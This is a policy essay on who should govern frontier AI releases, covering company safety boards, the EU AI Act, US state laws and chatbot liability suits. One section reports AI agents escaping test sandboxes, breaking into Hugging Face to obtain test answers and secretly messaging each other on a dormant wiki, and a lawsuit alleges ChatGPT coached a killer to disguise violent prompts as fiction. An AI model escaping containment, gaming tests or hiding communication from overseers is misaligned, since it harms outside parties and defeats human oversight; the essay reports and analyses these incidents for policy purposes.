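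Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of each other. At that pace, a regulator that took six months to review each model would still be reviewing one when several newer ones were ready. When somebody discovers a dangerous way around a filter, the developer can change the filter or withdraw the model the same day. Even if a regulator makes the decision, the company has to carry it out.

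However, a company has commercial reasons to release a model and bears only part of the cost if something goes wrong. Suppose a month of further safety work would cost a company $500 million in lost sales and reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that the catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, while the company could lose at most its own value of $100 billion.

- For society, the delay is worth $10 trillion × 1/10,000 = $1 billion, twice what it costs.
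- For the company, the delay is worth $100 billion × 1/10,000 = $10 million, a fiftieth of what it costs.

The company would release the model if it considered only its own finances, even though society would be better off if it waited. These numbers are invented, and people who run AI companies care about more than money. They and their families would also be in danger. But their competitors may not wait, and an executive who wants to be careful still has to explain the lost sales to investors.

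Companies also control much of the evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR (2026) reports that it was unpaid and had 10 business days of access to the model for capability tests. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. This work is useful evidence about the model, but it isn't an audit of Anthropic's decision. METR studied whether the model would speed up AI research, not whether it could help make weapons, and did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold.

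Anthropic has another threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which a model can cross if automation doubles AI's overall rate of progress. Whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed it was a close question, but Anthropic had the final say on its own rule and decided that the model had not. Mowshowitz disagreed, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate doesn't prove him right, because faster research may not bring equally fast progress in what models can do.

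*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Between 51% and 78% of them, depending on the type of risk, favoured having third parties set risk thresholds. The survey asked whether each of 27 measures would be effective and technically feasible, so an expert could agree that outside thresholds would reduce a risk without thinking that an outside body should have the final say over every release. The sample was also small, and people who study these dangers may be more inclined than others to want outside control.

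Anthropic itself accepts much of the case against company control. In its policy, it writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. The dispute is mainly about what companies should do until third parties have that role, and how much they should give up while their competitors give up nothing.

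### What internal checks can stop

A safety committee can delay a release if the company gives it that power. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, could hold back a model until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But such a committee relies on the company's staff for test results, so it can't do much about a danger that the tests missed or that nobody reported to it.

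The full board can also lawfully dismiss the chief executive, but the decision may not last if employees and investors refuse to accept it. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Whistleblower channels can reveal information that managers would rather keep quiet. Anthropic has a published policy for employees reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes protection against retaliation. An employee could use it to report that the company had skipped a test or misreported a result. But a report doesn't stop a release unless someone with authority acts on it, and a channel for reporting breaches is less useful to an employee who thinks the company is following a bad rule. The OpenAI reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case were roughly in that position.

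Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's public mission from commercial pressure. Fortune reported on its powers in October 2026, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they have less to gain from a rushed release. If a chief executive repeatedly ignored the safety policy, the trustees could elect directors willing to replace him. Stopping a single release would be much harder, because the trustees would have to learn about the problem, change the board and persuade the new directors to act before the model came out.

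The filing also disclosed that a single share, held through a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the directors the Trust elects. This lets the founders block investors who want to weaken safety rules to earn more. They keep the vote even if they give away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, and lose it only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. But the share offers no protection against the founders' own mistakes, and one of them, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive. The Trust is the main check on them inside the company. Its power has no end date but can be amended, so its ability to restrain the founders depends partly on who must approve an amendment.

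## What regulators and legislators can decide

A government can make a company act against its will, whereas Anthropic's trustees and directors have only the authority that the company's own documents give them. Legislators decide which powers of compulsion exist and what conditions must be met before anyone uses them. Regulators then apply those powers to particular products.

### Five kinds of power

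| Power | Trigger | Burden of proof | Speed | Sanction | Current law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | A developer is large enough, or a listed kind of incident occurs | The state must prove that the developer failed to publish or report | Days or weeks after an incident | Fines | California's SB 53 |
| Technical standard | A company wants to sell a covered product | The company must show that it meets the requirements | Years to write | Fines, removal from sale | EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems (delayed to December 2027) |
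| Permit or licence | A company wants to start or keep operating | The company must satisfy the regulator | Slow to grant, quick to restrict | Loss of the permit | California's rules for driverless cars |
| Inspection and orders to restrict | The regulator suspects a breach or a serious risk | The regulator must justify its action | Months | Fines, restriction, withdrawal | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models |
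| Recall | A product in use has a safety defect | The manufacturer must report defects it finds, and the regulator must prove any that it disputes | Days if the manufacturer agrees, years if it doesn't | Compulsory repair, fines | US National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act |

The outcome often depends on who has the burden of proof, because it is hard to prove either that a new technology is safe or that it is dangerous. When a product's safety is uncertain, it stays off the market if the company needs a permit, but stays on sale if a regulator has to justify an order against it. California restricted Waymo's permits without having to show how likely the next closed-lane incident was to kill someone.

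But permits also hold up safe products, and companies that already have one gain from their rivals' delay.

A disclosure rule lets a company do almost anything as long as it publishes the required facts. But it costs little, and regulators' stronger powers depend on it, since an inspector can't investigate an incident that nobody has reported.

Technical standards let a company check whether it has met a vague legal duty. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, and a standard can list which tests are enough to show that it is. Agreeing on such a list is slow. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023, and they missed their 2025 deadline.

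### What the EU can now do

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many tasks. The AI Act has imposed duties on their developers since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", the Act's term for dangers of large-scale harm, such as major cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control.

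The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. It prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". If the talks don't work, the Commission can:

- demand documents and information by a deadline, and fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- request access to a model so that it can run its own tests
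- request that a company reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it
- fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The Commission can fine a company that refuses its request to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request measures to reduce a risk only after its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but lets it request restriction or withdrawal whenever this is "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this sets a looser test for the more drastic step. A company would probably argue that withdrawing a model can't be necessary unless the Commission has evidence at least as strong as it would need to request risk-reduction measures.

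Under Article 93, the AI Office can restrict models, although Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex (2026) that it cannot and that fines are the most it can impose. He added, more convincingly, that a restriction may achieve little if people can still get the model on the internet.

The AI Office is small for its workload. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office has 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. It has since sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, so it has about one compliance official per company. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

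The EU has meanwhile delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as hiring and education will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The delay gives the standards bodies time to finish their standards, but job applicants whom an AI system wrongly rejects must wait longer for these rules to protect them. Bans on the most harmful practices, however, already apply.

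### Tests that got out of the laboratory

The first test of the Commission's new powers concerns AI agents that their developers were still evaluating. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google said in September that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in a cybersecurity test.

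OpenAI's researchers were testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so they had switched off the filters that block such work for the public. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

Testing of this kind finds hazards, but it can also create them. A developer that doesn't test may release a model without knowing what it can do. A developer that tests with the filters on may underestimate the model, but with the filters off, only the test environment prevents a model capable of attacking computers from reaching those outside the test.

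Much of what went wrong looks like a defect, since nobody would object to a test environment that agents couldn't leave. But a completely isolated test, though the safest, may also be the least informative, because an agent that can't reach anything realistic may behave differently from one that customers connect to their email and files.

If regulators punish every escape severely, companies may run fewer dangerous tests or look less closely at the results. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, a company has a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly. They would therefore require a minimum standard of testing.

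#### The Commission's inquiry

OpenAI and Anthropic first gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's requests to developers cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

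More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing investigations of both companies that could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. A spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. California took less than a week to restrict Waymo, but the Commission has a harder task because the California DMV already knew what the cars had done and controlled their permits.

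It also relies heavily on companies to notice their own incidents. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents spent two months passing messages to one another on a dormant German wiki, and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

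The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The wiki incident was a useful warning, but it fits neither category well because nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape in May.

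### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The companies can therefore argue that most of these incidents fall outside the law. OpenAI, for example, has said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model it never released.

The exemption is sensible because researchers need to be able to build systems that fail without treating every prototype as a finished product. It also fits the Act's design, which Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company offers something to others. It would also be unfair to fine a company under a rule when nobody could tell in advance what it covered.

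The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duty to reduce systemic risks lasts "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. It also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that the Commission would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

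Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a compromise in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. The paper points out that a company can put an AI system "into service" by supplying it for its own use in the EU. On this reading, the Act covers a system that a developer's staff use for everyday work, unless its sole purpose is scientific research. But testing before that internal use would arguably remain exempt. The definition also fits a test at an American office poorly, because it refers to use in the EU.

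The exemption may not cover the Hugging Face incident. It excludes testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents affected a real company, although OpenAI hadn't planned a real-world test. Arnold and Llerena describe only one of the two OpenAI models involved as unreleased. If the other was already on the European market, an exemption for work before release would not cover it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the incident, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported.

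The companies seem to have the better reading of the exemption's wording for a model that has only existed in a laboratory. That result is hard to defend as policy, because Hugging Face was no safer just because OpenAI hadn't released the model. Legislators could keep the exemption for experiments on a developer's own computers and end it when a test reaches someone else's. Lagodinsky says the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be as broad as the companies could claim.

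### American states and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. They normally have 15 days to report. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with revenue in the billions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

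SB 53 is clearer than the EU's Act in one respect, because it expressly requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. But none of the three state laws clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena explain that the laws share a definition with four categories of incident, three of which require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies only when a model:

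1. uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring
2. does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour
3. shows in the process that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

OpenAI's agents may have met the first condition, though breaking out isn't necessarily deception. They probably met the second, since the researchers were testing for hacking skill, not escape. The third is the hardest to satisfy because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. A company would need a thorough investigation to determine whether the conditions were met, but a report is meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, even when nobody has been hurt.

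They also object that the reports contain little more than a date and a short summary, and that some state laws restrict sharing what officials learn about internal use. A state agency could hold the first evidence of a national security threat and be unable to pass it to people who could act on it.

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come close to a permit system. It would bar companies from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends.

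The federal government can already restrict some models without a new AI law. In June, it issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But export controls exist mainly to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and they give the public little chance to see or contest the government's reasoning.

#### Overriding state law

Only Congress can replace state AI laws with a national rule. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have banned enforcement of those laws for ten years. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

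Supporters of an override argue that a model works the same way in every state, so 50 sets of rules would add cost without adding much safety. They also have a fair point that states lack the intelligence agencies and technical staff to judge threats to national security. But if Congress overrode the state laws before passing a federal law of similar strength, the public would lose the only American safety rules written for the most advanced models. A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

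### Anthropic's leaked bill and Amodei's proposals

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than legislation already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

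Much would depend on how courts interpreted "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose experts think a model has a 5% chance of helping someone cause a disaster within a year, and that the disaster would kill 10,000 people, for an average of 500 deaths. If the government has to prove that a disaster is likely and close, it will lose. If a 5% chance of 10,000 deaths counts as a catastrophic risk, the government might win, but it would still have to show that a danger spread over a year is imminent. OpenAI's reviewers also had trouble with the word "imminent" when they had to decide about the Tumbler Ridge account.

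There is a good argument for making the government go to court to block an AI model. An administration could otherwise block one because it disliked the company or the model's answers about politics, and millions of people would lose a tool they use. A judge is harder to pressure than an agency head whom the president can dismiss. But the developer holds most of the evidence, so placing a strict burden of proof on the government would protect the companies that had tested least. A compromise would let the government suspend a model briefly on reasonable suspicion, then require it to convince a judge that the model should stay blocked.

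In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stronger measures in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training before it produced a dangerous model. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

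At Anthropic's recent pace of releases, the waiting period could slow development noticeably. But the rule would apply only to a "much stronger" model. Someone would have to define that phrase, and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many smaller improvements.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term describes regulation that serves the industry it is meant to control. The strongest form of the objection is that large companies can afford rules that would ruin their smaller competitors. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but half at a start-up with $100 million. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as SB 53 does from its heaviest duties. But an exemption can't remain in place for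 a small company that builds a very dangerous model.

Sacks and the safety advocates both suspect Anthropic of writing rules that suit itself. Sacks expects the rules to be heavy enough to shut out rivals, while the advocates expect them to be too light to restrain anyone. Anthropic's interest in the outcome is a reason for legislators to examine each clause closely, but it isn't evidence that a particular clause is wrong.

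### Why public authority helps and where it falls short

Legislators have a better claim than a company's safety committee to decide how many wrongful refusals or false police reports people should put up with, because voters can remove legislators who set an unacceptable level of risk but can't remove the committee. Officials who are further from an election, such as those in the AI Office, have a weaker claim, and so do legislators when their laws leave the hardest judgements to these officials.

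A regulator is more independent than a developer because it doesn't lose sales when it delays a model. It can also compel a company to hand over evidence the company would prefer to keep private. This power matters because documents that a company selects are a poor basis for judging it. In the EU's inquiry, OpenAI and Anthropic had already cooperated voluntarily, but the AI Office still found their documents insufficient.

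Regulators are short of experts. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports that the European Commission plans to rely partly on outside scientists and specialised AI safety firms. They can fill gaps in the regulators' knowledge, but a firm that also sells services to AI developers may hesitate to offend them.

With so few staff, a regulator also has to choose which dangers to investigate first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns against enforcement that is "headline-driven" and neglects fundamental rights. Touzet's approach makes sense if the worst outcomes would come from the most capable models, but it would leave less time to investigate discrimination and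 privacy violations, which already affect people who seldom make the news.

Delay can be a problem both before and after a model is released. Bertuzzi notes that some advanced models may reach Europeans a few weeks later while companies complete their compliance work. After release, a regulator that acts slowly may find that the model is no longer in use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that developers could say they had shut down a model and were using another. He suggests measures to prevent a repeat, such as limiting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem. Such an order could also apply to the company's next model.

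No regulator can control a model everywhere. The EU can keep one off its own market, but it can't easily stop a test in San Francisco in which a model might break into a computer in Berlin. A regulator may also hesitate to use a power it clearly has because it fears retaliation. After the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

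These weaknesses don't show that companies should decide alone. A regulator that knows less than a developer can still require outside tests, set deadlines and punish false statements, and it can let the company choose how to fix a fault. The regulator should be slower to dictate technical details, because they go out of date quickly and the developer usually understands them better.

### What technical bodies can advise on

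Governments have set up specialist bodies to narrow the gap in expertise. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models and study how to evaluate them. Neither has its own power to block a release. Developers may therefore be more willing to share unfinished models with them, but can also ignore their advice.

An institute might find that a model raises a novice's chance of carrying out a certain attack from 1% to 3%, or that testers got around the model's filters in six hours. It can also explain how uncertain those figures are. Deciding how much danger is acceptable requires a separate judgment, as it does with nuclear limits. A government that asked an institute to certify a model as "safe" would be leaving that judgment to the institute, even though the request looks purely technical.

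A standards committee that specifies how many wrongful rejections a hiring system may produce is also deciding how much unfairness applicants must accept, even if the standard looks purely technical. Legislators can limit the committee's discretion by setting the level of protection themselves and asking the committee only how to measure it.

The EU's Scientific Panel has somewhat more influence. Its 60 independent experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October 2026 to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company if it gives good reasons. The panel can therefore help determine which dangers the Commission investigates, but the Commission decides whether the company has to change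 anything.

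## What courts decide after harm is done

A regulator can act on a hazard before it injures anyone, but a court needs a victim before it can award damages. Waymo's closed-lane incidents in the autumn of 2026 hurt nobody, so no road worker had a negligence claim. If a car had hit one, the worker would have had to prove four things:

1. Duty: the company owed the worker reasonable care. Anyone who puts cars on a road owes this to the people on it.
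2. Breach: the company took less care than a reasonable company would have, perhaps by keeping its cars on freeways after it knew they entered closed lanes.
3. Causation: with proper care the worker would probably have escaped injury, and the injury was a foreseeable result of the carelessness.
4. Damage: the worker suffered a real loss, such as a broken leg and six months' wages.

A person suing for negligence must show that four things are more likely than not: the defendant owed them a duty of care, the defendant breached it, they were harmed, and the breach caused the harm. When a chatbot user attacks somebody, the victim must prove the same four things against the chatbot's maker, but duty and causation are much harder to establish.

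### How much care is enough

To decide whether there was a breach, a court asks if the company should have taken some further precaution. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). The owner lacked care if

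B < PL

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had somebody aboard during working hours. A precaution rarely removes a risk completely, so P is best understood as how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose a chatbot company could spend $6 million a year on a second team to recheck conversations its software has flagged. Without the team, there is a 10% chance each year that a flagged user will carry out an attack that a police report would have prevented. The team would cut that chance to 4%. An attack would do $120 million of harm. All these figures are invented.

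PL = (0.10 − 0.04) × $120 million = $7.2 million

The team costs less than the expected harm it would prevent (PL), so the company is negligent if it does without one. But if the team lowered the chance of harm by four percentage points instead of six, PL would be $4.8 million, less than the team's cost, and the company would not be negligent. No court could measure the reduction precisely enough to tell which figure was right.

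The burden, B, is uncertain too. If the second team also reported 500 more harmless users a year, and they suffered an average of $5,000 of harm, the true burden would be $8.5 million and the company would not be negligent. Those 500 people would not be in the courtroom, so the judge would hear about them only if the company's lawyers brought them up.

Jurors must also estimate P as it looked before the attack, although they know the attack happened. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this kind of judgment in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked one group of participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and 24% said yes. They told another group that the city had gone without the precaution and the flood had happened, and 57% found the city negligent.

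### Whether a chatbot is a product

A victim can sue over a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective in California if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers. The court considers whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and how much less useful the product would have been. Many other states make the victim prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

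Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability rules, which developed around machines, to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product, partly because liability might make authors afraid to publish.

The leading chatbot ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on characters in the Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at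 that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

The ruling left both questions open for other courts. One trial judge made it early in the case, and no appeal court reviewed it. Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families. In November 2025, before any trial, Character Technologies stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats, possibly because of the litigation.

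OpenAI is fighting similar claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot. A company can still be liable for making a vulnerable person worse, but an earlier illness makes it harder to establish what would have happened without ChatGPT.

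Families are still in court in San Francisco over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible for suicides (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, 2026). The state court there is coordinating 33 suits, including one over the death of a Lebanese 15-year-old (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

A case about medical advice may be a harder test of the distinction between a product and the ideas it contains. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. The comparison OpenAI could make to the mushroom book seems weak, because an encyclopedia gives every reader the same text, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote a plan for one patient.

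The free-speech question has also come up in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow argues that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in California in April 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Thirty people who had been at the school followed in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* (2026). In The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), Premier Eby blames the new suits on OpenAI's decision to withdraw from mediation.

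The families accuse OpenAI of failing to warn the police and of aiding and abetting the attack. They also allege that ChatGPT's design is inherently dangerous (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*). In its own suit, filed in September, British Columbia focuses on the failure to notify the police and also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented how safe ChatGPT was. The court has not ruled on any of these allegations.

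#### Duty

People ordinarily have no legal duty to stop one stranger from attacking another. *Tarasoff* made an exception for therapists because of their "special relationship" with patients. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says that a chatbot has no such relationship with its users under current law (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). If the judge agrees, the claim that OpenAI should have called the police could fail before anyone examines what its reviewers did.

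The plaintiffs have two ways around this. They can argue that OpenAI took on a duty when it chose to screen conversations and have investigators assess them, though a ruling on that ground would give other companies a reason to stop screening. Or they can rely on the claim about ChatGPT's design, which doesn't require a special relationship because manufacturers are responsible for dangers their own products create.

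A stalking victim's suit may be a better test of the duty to warn. The woman, suing as Jane Doe, alleges that OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account over "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and failed to warn people named in his chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If that is true, OpenAI had identifiable people to warn, as the psychologist in *Tarasoff* did.

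#### Breach

Mark Stacey, whose wife Shannda Aviugana-Durand died at the school, alleges in an amended complaint filed on 8 December that OpenAI's investigators recommended contacting the RCMP and that the company twice refused. He also alleges that ChatGPT advised the killer to present violent prompts as fiction, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

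The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved. In a motion of 6 December, OpenAI also denied that Altman took part or that its valuation influenced the decision. Evidence of such a motive would badly damage OpenAI's case. Without it, the plaintiffs have to show that rejecting the investigators' recommendation was unreasonable, and a manager can reasonably disagree with an investigator.

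The plaintiffs may not be able to use OpenAI's new referral criteria to prove negligence, even though the company says it would refer the same account today. Federal courts generally exclude evidence of improvements made after an injury for that purpose, so that companies aren't afraid to make them. The exclusion wouldn't cover a change made before the shooting, so the date OpenAI loosened its criteria could matter a great deal. OpenAI has not given that date.

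#### Causation

*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia's lawyers wrote that "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Under the usual test, they need to show that a call probably would have prevented it. If a jury thought a call had a 40% chance of preventing the attack, the plaintiffs would normally get nothing on this claim, while at 60% they could recover their full damages.

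Both sides can use the chat logs as evidence. Harrison Dupré reports that the killer's use of ChatGPT dropped significantly in late 2025, after OpenAI added new guardrails and moved to phase out GPT-4o, the model the families blame. The drop suggests that a safer design was available, but also that the chatbot played a smaller part in her life in the last months before the attack. Stacey alleges that the chatbot's final message came on the day of the shooting, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

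In its December motion, as EconoTimes describes it, OpenAI says that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and that more than 10,000 messages never mentioned the school or any plaintiff. The lack of any mention in those messages supports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have foreseen this attack, but police can visit a person without knowing which school she might attack. The refusals show that the safeguards often worked, but the plaintiffs can cite them as further signs that OpenAI could have known more.

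#### Where to hold the trial

In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that British Columbia is the better place to try them. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports the company's argument that the witnesses and records are in the province and that the case involves local policing, mental health care and gun regulation. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, responded that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account.

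Both arguments are reasonable, since a trial would have to examine a decision made in California and what Canadian police would have done. The trial's location could also affect how much the families receive. In 1978, Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering, and inflation has since raised the cap to more than C$450,000. British Columbia's law also doesn't compensate relatives for grief. American juries can award far more, though a California judge might still apply British Columbia's law. On 11 February 2027, the court will hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss.

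### The fight over the chat history

British Columbia asked OpenAI for the killer's chat history, and the company refused. Once the logs were part of the lawsuits, OpenAI tried to keep them sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the company had not given compelling enough reasons and ordered most of the logs released, CP24 reports.

OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy. OpenAI had also cited the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found it hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding could matter for police referrals, because a company the Act doesn't cover has more freedom to report a threat that isn't urgent. But Corley was deciding only what to unseal, so another court could decide differently after a fuller argument.

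Corley granted the plaintiffs' request to withhold advice about making explosives and other weapons. She denied their request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case.

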